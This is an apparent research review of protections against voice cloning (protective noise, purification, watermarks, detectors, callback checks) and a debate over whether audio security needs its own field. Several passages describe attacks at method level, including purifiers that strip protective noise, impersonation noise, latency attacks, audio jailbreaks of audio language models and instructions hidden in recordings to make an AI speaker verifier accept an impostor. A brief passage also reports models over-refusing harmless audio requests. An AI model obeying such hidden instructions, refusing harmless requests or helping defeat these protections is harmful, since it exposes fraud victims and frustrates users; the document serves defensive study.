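To copy a voice well, an attacker can fine-tune a synthesiser on the victim's recordings. At each step, a program measures the gap between the model's speech and the real recording, then adjusts the model to shrink it. In *SafeSpeech*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) add noise to the recording that makes this gap small from the outset, which leaves the model little to learn. The noise also steers the model towards producing noise instead of speech. Their program searches for the change that minimises

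|*x̂* − *x′*| + *β* · (KL(*x̂*, *z*) + |*x̂* − *z*|)

- *x′* is the protected recording, *x̂* is the speech that a stand-in model produces from it, and *z* is random noise, all as spectrograms.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution of values differs from another.
- *β* sets the weight of the second goal. The group uses 10.

A further term penalises changes that listeners would notice, and no sample changes by more than about 3% of full volume.

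A speaker can't know which model an attacker will choose. But developers train nearly every synthesiser to make its output resemble the recording, so noise that targets that comparison should work on many models. The group prepared its noise on BERT-VITS2, then fine-tuned that model and four others on the protected recordings. The table gives the word error rate of the resulting speech and its similarity to the real speaker. A similarity of 1 means an identical voice, and the group counts any score above 0.25 as a successful clone.

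| Model | Word error rate, unprotected → protected | Similarity, unprotected → protected |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-VITS2 | 24% → 100% | 0.60 → 0.20 |
| StyleTTS2 | 24% → 58% | 0.59 → −0.01 |
| MB-iSTFT-VITS | 21% → 95% | 0.67 → 0.17 |
| VITS | 20% → 93% | 0.65 → 0.18 |
| GlowTTS | 31% → 102% | 0.47 → 0.08 |

Listeners in an 80-person study agreed with these measures, rating the quality of clones of unprotected speech 4.68 out of 5 on average and clones of protected speech 1.07. The noise also worked against models that copy a voice from one clip without further training. Similarity fell from 0.885 to 0.094 for F5-TTS, though it still reached 0.301 for FishSpeech.

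Many commercial cloning services accept only audio and transcribe it themselves. *E2E-VGuard* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) exploits this by adding protective noise to recordings. Part of the noise makes the speech recogniser transcribe the wrong sentence, as in Carlini and Wagner's attack, so the synthesiser learns to pair text with the wrong sounds. Another part changes the features from which models extract a voice. The program measures those features with several encoders, which should help the noise work on unfamiliar models. A penalty based on masking, like the one Qin and colleagues used, keeps the noise hard to hear.

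The group fine-tuned six models on protected recordings and compared the two methods. Each cell gives the word error rate and the similarity. The E2E-VGuard column shows results for the version that moves the voice away from the original but not toward any particular speaker.

| Model | Unprotected | SafeSpeech | E2E-VGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-SoVITS | 3%, 0.69 | 45%, 0.34 | 66%, 0.12 |
| CosyVoice | 4%, 0.70 | 9%, 0.46 | 22%, 0.09 |
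| Llasa-1B | 3%, 0.64 | 9%, 0.29 | 75%, 0.16 |
| Llasa-8B | 7%, 0.64 | 17%, 0.27 | 80%, 0.13 |
| StyleTTS2 | 2%, 0.73 | 5%, 0.37 | 46%, 0.08 |
| VITS | 8%, 0.71 | 106%, 0.18 | 96%, 0.11 |

SafeSpeech does much worse here than in its own paper. Five of the six clones exceed the 0.25 limit, and StyleTTS2 gets 5% of words wrong after training on protected speech, compared with 58% in the earlier test. Mistakes in the automatic transcripts are unlikely to explain this, since they should make cloning harder. But StyleTTS2 also did better in the later test after training on unprotected speech, with 2% of words wrong instead of 24%, so the two tests must have differed in their training or their recordings. SafeSpeech's protection may depend on such details, which the attacker controls.

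E2E-VGuard also worked on commercial cloning services from ByteDance, Alibaba and MiniMax, whose internals the group couldn't see. It cut average similarity from 0.689 to 0.203. Similarity stayed below 0.25 on all seven tested models that copy a voice from a single clip, but five of them still got fewer than 10% of words wrong. Those five produced clear speech in someone else's voice, which an attacker couldn't use to impersonate the victim but could still use for an invented bank employee such as Balonx's "Carolina".

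Both methods make the published recording sound worse. Nearly all of SafeSpeech's listeners recognised the protected speaker as the same person, but they rated the recording's naturalness at 3.19 out of 5. E2E-VGuard's recordings scored 1.95 on a standard measure of speech quality that runs from −0.5 to 4.5. People who earn their living from their voice may not accept this loss of quality. Xu (2026), in *Silence-the-Mimic*, tries to reduce it by calculating the masking thresholds in advance and never exceeding them by more than a chosen margin, which avoids a slow search for the right balance between protection and quality. Xu reports that the method sounds better than two older ones and runs up to 45 times as fast.

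### What a clean-up can undo

An attacker who suspects that a recording is protected can try to remove the protective noise before cloning the voice. Zhang and colleagues tested SafeSpeech against DEMUCS, a neural network that removes background noise. DEMUCS cut the clone's word error rate from nearly 100% to 57% and raised its similarity to the real voice to 0.284. Zhang and colleagues call the result dissimilar, though it passes their own threshold for a successful clone. A victim would still struggle to follow speech with more than half its words wrong.

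A similar denoiser removed more of E2E-VGuard's effect on the words. The two models in that test then got only 23% and 34% of words wrong, with similarities of 0.243 and 0.261. An attacker who knows the method could also type the transcript by hand, which is little work for a few minutes of audio, but that would not restore the voice. Without the part of the noise aimed at speech recognition, similarity on GPT-SoVITS stayed at 0.12, and 49% of words were still wrong.

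In independent tests, SafeSpeech mostly withstood ordinary denoising. *RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested it against 18 open-source cloning models, and SafeSpeech and a variant of it disrupted most of them more than the other protections did. Denoising the protected recordings with DEMUCS slightly improved some models' clones, but in most cases they were still clearly worse than clones made from clean recordings.

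DEMUCS was built to remove sounds such as traffic, though, and an informed attacker would choose a tool meant for protective noise. One such method is purification, in which a generative model trained on clean speech rebuilds the recording and removes much of the added noise. *De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested purification on three older protections, AntiFake, AttackVC and VoiceGuard, using six cloning programs. Two speaker verification systems checked whether each clone matched the victim. On average, they accepted 4 to 16% of clones made from protected recordings, and 66 to 86% after the paper's own purification method was applied. Twenty listeners also found that purification brought the clones closer to the real voice.

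*TTS-Guard* (2026) reports a similar drop in AntiFake's protection rate, from 97% to 41%, after the same treatment. Knowing about the purifier didn't help the protector much either. Fan's group used full access to the purifier to tailor one protection method's noise to withstand it, but one of the two verification systems still accepted more than 80% of the clones.

The failure of the three older methods doesn't prove that SafeSpeech would fail too, because they disguise the speaker's identity, whereas SafeSpeech tries to stop a model from learning at all. SafeSpeech withstood AudioPure, the most effective of the earlier purifiers in Fan and colleagues' tests: the cloned speech still had 86% of its words wrong and a speaker similarity of only 0.227. But none of these papers tests SafeSpeech or E2E-VGuard against the stronger purifier that defeated the three older methods.

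A speaker also has to choose the noise before publishing and can't change it on downloaded copies, so an attacker can keep those copies until a better purifier appears. Even wide adoption would leave gaps, because most people's older recordings have no protection and a fraudster can record a victim by phoning them. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker has no unprotected recording of the victim, and Xu assumes that the attacker can't record the victim directly.

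### The same noise as an attack

Developers of cloning services have a legitimate reason to make protective noise fail, because an attacker could add a little noise to a recording of their own voice and make the service speak in someone else's. Li, Shi and colleagues at Duke Kunshan University and the phone maker OPPO study this attack in *Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defenses in Speaker Embedding based Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech System*. Like AntiFake, the attack changes a recording until its speaker embedding resembles another person's, but here the impostor adds the noise.

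The group tried two defences, adversarial training and purification. In adversarial training, developers add noise to recordings and label them with the true speaker. They then train the speaker encoder on these recordings together with normal speech, so it learns to ignore the noise. Purification runs before the encoder and requires no retraining.

The table gives results for a system based on VITS. The ranges cover two ways of making the noise. A defence succeeds if the altered recording's embedding is closest to the true speaker's. The last column compares the synthetic speech with that speaker's real voice.

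| Defence | Success rate | Similarity of the synthetic speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–0.5% | 0.02–0.05 |
| Adversarial training on the stronger noise | 96–98% | 0.33–0.36 |
| Purification | 84–91% | 0.15–0.18 |
| (No noise added) | | 0.37 |

Adversarial training restores nearly all of the original similarity, while purification, despite its high success rate, restores less than half because it also removes some of the speaker's characteristics. On a second system, built around a language model, purification succeeded 89 to 92% of the time and restored similarity to about 0.4, compared with 0.57 without noise.

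Both defences have drawbacks. Adversarial training on the stronger noise raised the encoder's error rate on ordinary speech from about 1% to 4.6%. Training on weaker noise raised it less, but the defence then succeeded against the stronger noise only 62% of the time. Purification damages clean recordings, so Li and colleagues put a classifier in front of it to pick out the altered ones. The classifier recognised every example of the types of noise it was trained on, but they had not yet tested it on others.

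A company that hardens its service in this way protects people from impostors, but it also weakens the noise some of them add to their own recordings, because the encoder cannot distinguish noise meant to impersonate someone from noise meant to prevent cloning. This applies most directly to protections that disguise the speaker embedding. When Zhang and colleagues used adversarial training against SafeSpeech, with added noise as strong as the protection, the clone still got 83% of words wrong and had a speaker similarity of 0.19.

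Purification is less attractive to an attacker when it lowers the quality of the attacker's own clones. *TTS-Guard* describes a way to check who owns the model behind a cloning service by submitting specially altered voice samples. The operator of a stolen model could purify every customer upload, but the check still worked 83% of the time, and clone quality fell by 0.42 points. A fraudster who needs only one convincing call can accept that loss more easily than a company selling voices.

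### Marks hidden in synthetic speech

A watermark identifies synthetic speech after someone has made it. Typically, one neural network adds a faint pattern to the speech, and another checks a recording for it and may read a short code that identifies the source. Xu writes that these patterns tend to survive processing and even cloning, but gives no measurements.

Compression threatens an inaudible watermark because it discards detail that people don't hear, which is where the pattern has to be. Developers can prepare for this by compressing the marked speech during training, so that the network that adds the pattern learns to put it where more of it survives. Re-recording adds echo and room noise. Tests of protective noise offer some indirect evidence that a faint pattern can survive this, although a watermark has to remain readable, whereas protective noise only has to disrupt cloning. Zhang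 and colleagues played speech protected by E2E-VGuard through a laptop and recorded it on phones about a metre away. Clones of those recordings got 73% of words wrong, compared with 17% for clones of unprotected speech recorded in the same way.

Neural re-encoding is probably the hardest test for a watermark, because a neural codec generates a new sound wave. Unless the watermark's developers prepared for that codec, the new wave may not contain the watermark. Roh and colleagues made their attack survive compression by changing the numbers inside a neural codec, and a watermark built that way might survive better too. An informed attacker could still try several codecs and, if the watermark's detector is public, check each result.

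An attacker who uses an open model can generate speech without a watermark instead of having to remove one. Developers often add the watermark in a separate step after synthesis, and anyone who runs the software can delete that step. Developers can instead train a model so that its speech always carries the watermark, but a user with the weights can retrain the model or choose another. All 18 of the main models in *RVCBench* are open source.

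Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio to mark the output in a machine-readable form, where technically feasible, so that software can detect it as artificial. Anyone who uses such a system professionally to make a deepfake must also disclose that it is artificial. The Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its other rules, but not from this article. An open model's developer may therefore have to include a mark, but a criminal could still delete it.

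A missing watermark is therefore almost no evidence that a voice is real. Detecting a watermark is more useful. Balonx used a voice from ElevenLabs, so if that speech carried a watermark that survived the phone line, the victim's phone company could recognise it and ElevenLabs could close the account. But an attacker who could copy the watermark might add it to a genuine recording to make the recording look fake.

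### Detectors and unfamiliar voices

Detectors look for traces that synthesis leaves in the sound, so they don't need the cooperation of whoever made the speech. Researchers usually report a detector's equal error rate, which is the share of fakes it misses when it is set to wrongly flag the same share of real recordings. Random guessing gives an equal error rate of 50%.

Detectors do well on speech from a generator they were trained on. Cui, Salvi and colleagues (2026), in *Detector-Guided Vocoder Training for Adversarial Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, trained three detectors on real speech and the output of one synthesiser, then tested them on more speech from the same sources. The detectors' equal error rates were 0.85%, 3.4% and 5.8%.

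Jin and colleagues give a better idea of how detectors perform on unfamiliar generators. They ran nine existing detectors, without further training, on 300 real recordings and on 300 clones from each of their 18 models. The median error rate across the detectors ranged from 0.67% for OZSpeech to 41.33% for Qwen3-TTS, so an attacker who reads these results can choose Qwen3-TTS. The median was below 10% for only five models and above 30% for six.

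Even the lowest error rate for a familiar generator would produce mostly false alarms on a phone line where cloned voices are rare. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 calls a day, ten of them in cloned voices. With an error rate of 0.85%, a detector would probably catch all ten clones but also flag about 85 real customers, so only about one alarm in ten would be correct. With an error rate of 41.33%, it would miss about four of the ten clones and flag more than 4,000 real customers. The bank could reasonably use the more accurate detector to decide which callers need another check, but the other would be almost useless.

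A detector on a live call must give its warning before the victim reads out a password or approves a payment, but it can listen in the background and doesn't have to match the pace of conversation. A scam involving a fake bank employee may take several minutes, while a panicked call from a "relative" may leave only seconds. Waiting for more speech gives the detector more evidence but delays the warning. The phone line may also hide traces of synthesis. In *RVCBench*, simulated telephone transmission distorted the spectrum of cloned speech more noticeably than other forms of compression did.

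Developers can retrain detectors on each new generator, but attackers can also train generators to evade detectors. Cui and colleagues found that this can greatly raise detectors' error rates, even for a detector not used in the training.

### Checks that don't depend on the sound

JUMPSEC's advice to call back on a known number works because even a perfect copy of the finance director's voice doesn't help a fraudster answer the director's phone. An employee should dial the known number instead of returning a missed call, because fraudsters can fake the number shown on the screen.

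Calling back can fail if the fraudster has taken over the victim's phone number or if the real person doesn't answer. A scammer posing as a grandchild may say their phone is broken, to explain both the strange number and why calling back won't work. The family could then ask for a code word agreed in advance. Unlike a voice, a code word doesn't appear in public recordings, and the family can change it after someone uses it. It should not be a pet's name or anything else a stranger could find online.

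A code word does not protect against the attack that IBM's X-Force team demonstrated, in which software intercepts a conversation between two real people and changes only some of their words. The real relative would give the correct code word, and the software would pass it on before replacing the account number. Calling back over an ordinary phone line would help if the attacker had compromised only an internet phone service, but not if the attacker had installed malware on one of the phones. Confirming the account number another way, such as in person or through a banking app on a different device, would protect against both.

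These checks already exist and cost little, but they are not widely used. Their main weakness is that a frightened or hurried person may skip them. Families can reduce this risk only by practising, but a company can set its payment system to hold any transfer to a new account until a second employee has called the supplier on a number already on file.

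## Does audio need a security research field of its own?

Some defences, such as calling a supplier back, require no research on sound. Researchers who argue for a separate field of audio security have to show that other threats do require it. Gao and colleagues list "audio security" among TTSlow's keywords and say they have found a new problem within it. One part of the subject, speaker verification, already has its own community, which has held the ASVspoof challenges since 2015. The dispute is over the rest, such as attacks that delay speech or hide instructions. Research on these could join speaker verification in a field with its own tests, conferences and funding, or general machine learning security researchers could do it with help from speech specialists.

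### What is different about sound

Luo and colleagues argue that sound is harder to defend than text because it is continuous. A text filter can search for forbidden words, or flag strings of nonsense by using a language model to measure how improbable they are. An attacker can alter a sound wave slightly in countless ways, so it is hard to block unsafe recordings without also rejecting useful ones. They think this is why defences lag behind attacks, and that time alone won't let defences catch up.

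But images are continuous too, and TTSlow and the noise attack by Cheng and colleagues both use projected gradient descent, a search method that became standard in image research. TTSlow also takes its list of look-alike characters from TextBugger, an attack on text models. Luo's group itself says attacks on audio have multiplied partly because people can easily adapt methods from vision and language. If attacks carry over, some defences probably do too.

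Knowledge of what happens to a sound between the loudspeaker and the listener is harder to borrow from other fields. An expert on images has no reason to know that a microphone can turn ultrasound into a voice, or which frequencies a phone codec keeps. Defences can depend on such knowledge too. Luo and colleagues describe ALMGuard, whose developers found that audio language models rely on particular frequency bands to distinguish safe requests from unsafe ones. The models use different bands to understand speech, so a defence can alter the safety-related bands and leave the words intelligible.

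The attack in TTSlow requires none of this knowledge. It changes the text or the speaker embedding, so the altered input never passes through air or a codec, and nobody hears it. TTSlow is therefore a weak example of why sound needs special treatment, even though it is the paper that calls its subject "audio security".

### Time limits and safety training borrowed from text

A defence for live speech has to finish before the caller notices a pause, and Feng and colleagues say researchers have rarely studied systematically how much delay defences add. But a car that detects obstacles with lasers has even less time, and Gu and colleagues cite work on real-time defences for such cars. The time limit is a good reason to report delay in every test of a speech defence, but general security researchers could do that too.

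The limits of safety training are a better argument for audio security specialists. Most audio language models are built around a language model that developers trained to refuse harmful text. According to Luo and colleagues, that training takes no account of how a request sounds, so a model may refuse a typed request but comply when the same words are spoken in a certain accent or tone. They cite the benchmark JALMBench, in which audio attacks succeeded more often than text attacks, and prompt-based defences reduced the problem but did not solve it. In AOR-Bench, models made the opposite mistake, often refusing harmless requests because they ignored background sounds that made the innocent meaning clear.

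Some risks don't arise in text. Luo and colleagues describe HearSay, a benchmark in which models inferred a speaker's gender, social status and health with high accuracy from short clips. Another benchmark, AGL1K, shows that models can work out where someone is by combining background sounds with clues in the speech. A tester who used only transcripts would miss most of these risks.

These results show that text researchers can't do the work alone, but not that audio needs its own field. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (2025) reviews attacks through sound and images together. A field that studied every kind of input could cover both if it included people who understood speech.

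The separate audio communities do need to work together on one newer threat. Kamel and colleagues describe speaker verification systems that use an audio language model to judge whether a voice belongs to the expected person. An impostor could hide an instruction in the recording telling the model to accept the voice. Researchers who detect fake voices and those who study injected instructions may know little about each other's field. Kamel's group says researchers have only begun to examine this threat.

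### Was synthesis tested late?

Gao and colleagues call TTSlow the first systematic study of whether speech synthesis stays fast under attack. The table shows when researchers published similar attacks on other models. Most entries from 2022 to 2024 come from two general surveys, *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) and *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026).

| Year | Models that researchers slowed down | Attack |
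|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Text models, including translation | Sponge examples |
| 2022 | Translation; image captioning | NMTSloth; NICGSlowDown |
| 2023 | Speech recognition | SlothSpeech |
| 2024 | Models that answer questions about images or videos | Verbose Images; Verbose Samples |
| 2024 | Speech synthesis | TTSlow |
| 2026 | Speech language models | *Never Stop Speaking* |

Attacks on speech synthesis came four years after the first attacks on text, which supports the claim that nobody was responsible for checking it. But attacks on models that discuss images and videos date from the same year as TTSlow, so speech synthesis was not the only area attacked late. General researchers also move on to new kinds of model. For example, Haque was an author of both 2022 attacks before turning to speech recognition with colleagues.

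### An old weakness with an existing category

All of these attacks on models that generate output one piece at a time exploit the model's control over when to stop. Cheng and colleagues stress that text attacks did poorly on speech models, but their own method works mainly by suppressing the stop signal. The difference between the text and speech attacks is the kind of input the attacker can alter.

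General frameworks already have a place for this. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and of ways to reduce the damage. In the 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) classify attacks by three things:

- the attacker's goal, which may be to harm availability, integrity or privacy
- what the attacker can reach and change
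- how much the attacker knows about the model

They also cover prompt injection, misuse and the security of AI agents. According to the security company Adversa AI, the edition's additions include energy-latency attacks, which exhaust computing resources.

The threats to speech systems fit easily into existing security categories. TTSlow is an availability attack by someone who knows the model's weights. AudioHijack, which hides instructions in a recording, is indirect prompt injection. Cloning a relative's voice to ask for money is misuse.

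However, the taxonomy's categories don't include test procedures, so anyone using them to test a phone agent still has to decide which codecs to include, how long a caller will wait and whether listeners can hear the change. Speech specialists are the obvious people to make those choices, but they could write them up as an audio supplement to a general framework.

Two other arguments favor treating this work as part of general security. One is that ordinary engineering can fix most runaway speech, which is a strong argument for delay and a weaker one for garbled words. The other is that most recorded losses come from deceiving people, which holds even for incidents that researchers cite as evidence of weak voice authentication. Kamel and colleagues open their survey with three frauds, including a 2019 case in which criminals cloned a German chief executive's voice and obtained €220,000. In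 at least two of the three, the criminals fooled an employee, so better voice authentication would have helped only if the company had used it on the call.

### What recent surveys leave out

Surveys show which problems researchers regard as belonging together. The next table compares how six of them treat attacks that slow speech systems down.

| Survey | Subject | Attacks that slow speech systems down |
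|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Trustworthiness of audio language models | No category for them |
| Kamel and colleagues | Attacks on voice authentication | Outside its scope |
| Feng and colleagues | Jailbreaks of audio language models | Outside its scope |
| Gu and colleagues | Latency attacks on all kinds of model | Covers recognition and synthesis |
| *Energy-Latency Attacks* | Attacks on time and energy use | Cites SlothSpeech |
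| *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* | Wasteful computation in language models | Lists an attack on audio and sensor data |

Only the three general surveys about delay cover it in audio systems, since the three audio surveys have no category for it. Luo's group, for example, uses the categories of hallucination, robustness, safety, privacy, fairness and authentication, none of which includes availability. A researcher who studies slow speech generation would find more related work in the general surveys, which weakens the claim that TTSlow opened a branch of audio security.

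Audio surveys also divide the subject narrowly. Kamel's group searched nearly 5,000 records and kept 86 studies, leaving out papers on speech recognition alone and any systematic review of defences. Each of the six earlier surveys they consider closest to theirs covered only one of their four kinds of attack. This fragmentation is a fair argument for more contact between the groups, though Kamel's group reduced it simply by writing a broader survey.

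Later papers have mostly treated TTSlow as one attack among many. Gu and colleagues group it with attacks on text and images. Cheng and colleagues, whose work on speech is the closest successor to TTSlow, discuss SlothSpeech in their introduction but don't name TTSlow in their review of earlier attacks.

### Counting attacks, defences and benchmarks

Luo and colleagues call the balance between attack and defence research starkly unequal but give no count of papers. They name five kinds of attack and describe three defences against jailbreaks. Feng and colleagues looked more closely at jailbreaks and found more defences. They cite just under 30 papers on attacks and 13 on defences, with three papers counted in both groups.

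A ratio of about two to one is a smaller imbalance than Luo describes, and it comes from one selective review. Some imbalance is also normal in security research, because an attack can be worth publishing if it works once, while a defence has to hold against many attacks. Showing that audio is unusual would require comparing its ratio with those for text and images.

Luo's group also says that researchers on audio language models lack a comprehensive safety leaderboard. The group's own table lists more than 60 benchmarks and marks 14 of them as testing safety. One of these, AudioTrust, also covers hallucination, privacy, authentication and robustness. But researchers haven't agreed on a common test like the one ASVspoof has provided for fake voices.

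None of the table's categories covers availability. AudioMarathon measures computing time and memory, but it uses long recordings and includes no attacker. Gao's and Cheng's groups defined success differently, so nobody can compare their success rates. A shared test of delay would fix this without a new field. The organisers of an existing benchmark could add hostile inputs and report how long a caller waits.

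### Who pays, and whether products change

TTSlow received funding from two general AI programmes, the AI Singapore Programme of Singapore's National Research Foundation and a national initiative for large language models that the foundation runs with the Infocomm Media Development Authority. Companies including Nokia Bell Labs and the phone maker OPPO have also taken part in research on attacks and defences. Researchers have thus found money for individual projects without a dedicated fund, but a few examples aren't enough to tell how many proposals failed or whether such grants could sustain a long-running benchmark.

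Evidence of changes to products is harder to find. The paper on TTSlow doesn't mention any contact with the developers of SpeechT5 or VITS. Hugging Face's documentation for SpeechT5 gives the same default length limit that TTSlow's longest outputs appear to have reached, so the maintainers don't seem to have lowered it. Microsoft helped catalogue sponge examples, which told other developers about the problem but didn't fix it.

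OpenAI's classifier against unwanted voice imitation shows that a company can act on an audio problem when its own staff find it in their product. It isn't evidence that companies fix their models in response to outside researchers' papers. But companies may make such fixes without announcing them, so the lack of announcements is only weak evidence that the papers had no effect.

### Does publishing attacks help attackers?

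Gao and colleagues put TTSlow's code and sample recordings online. This may save attackers the work of inventing the method, but the usual argument for publishing is that developers can't fix what they haven't measured. SlothSpeech's experiments support this argument because they showed that even an unaltered recording could make a speech recogniser run to its limit, which a developer would want to know whether or not anyone planned to exploit it.

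The reply is most convincing when the people at risk can act on the news. An operator who reads about TTSlow can lower the output cap the same day, but someone whose recordings are already online with protective noise can do little once a paper explains how to remove it. Publishing that paper may still prevent more harm than it causes, because readers learn not to rely on the noise in future, though the harm falls on those who already relied on it.

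Researchers can reduce the harm by telling developers privately and giving them time to fix the problem before publication. This works well for a commercial service with one operator, but less well for a public model, because the developer can't recall the copies people already have. Researchers could still publish the measurements and the defence while withholding files that work against a particular service, though other groups would then find the results harder to check.

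Publishing papers on perturbations probably adds little to today's fraud, though it is unclear how much criminals gain from them. The fraud kit Balonx used the normal functions of commercial models, and Kamel and colleagues say perturbations often fail when someone plays them aloud. The risk would grow if researchers released a sound that steered many voice agents over an ordinary phone line, since anyone could play it.

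### Findings that would decide the question

The case for a separate field would be stronger if general defences kept failing on sound for reasons that only speech specialists could explain. To test this, researchers could ask a team experienced with text and images and a team experienced with speech to protect the same voice agent, then attack both versions through real phones and loudspeakers. If the speech team's version repeatedly did much better, with the same delay and the same number of mistaken refusals, that would be good evidence that speech expertise matters.

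Finding more conflicts like the one between hardening cloning services and protecting people's recordings would also strengthen the case for a separate field. If they proved common, researchers would need to test recognition, verification and synthesis together, and a general security group might not notice how a fix to one affected the others.

The case for folding audio security into general security research would be stronger if the same tests and limits worked for text, images and speech with only small adjustments. Researchers could apply the same limits on output, memory and requests to a text service and a voice service, then compare how long genuine users waited under attack. Similar waits would suggest that protecting availability doesn't require a separate audio field. The case would also be stronger if the attacks that work best on sound files also worked best over the phone, because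 general security researchers could then rank threats without specialist equipment.

Funders could use incident reports to decide which work to fund first. They would have a reason to fund audio research directly if operators traced real outages or unauthorised payments to sounds designed to attack their systems. If the reported incidents still involved people who believed a familiar voice, more of the money should go to the banks, phone companies and employers that can check a request before anyone pays.
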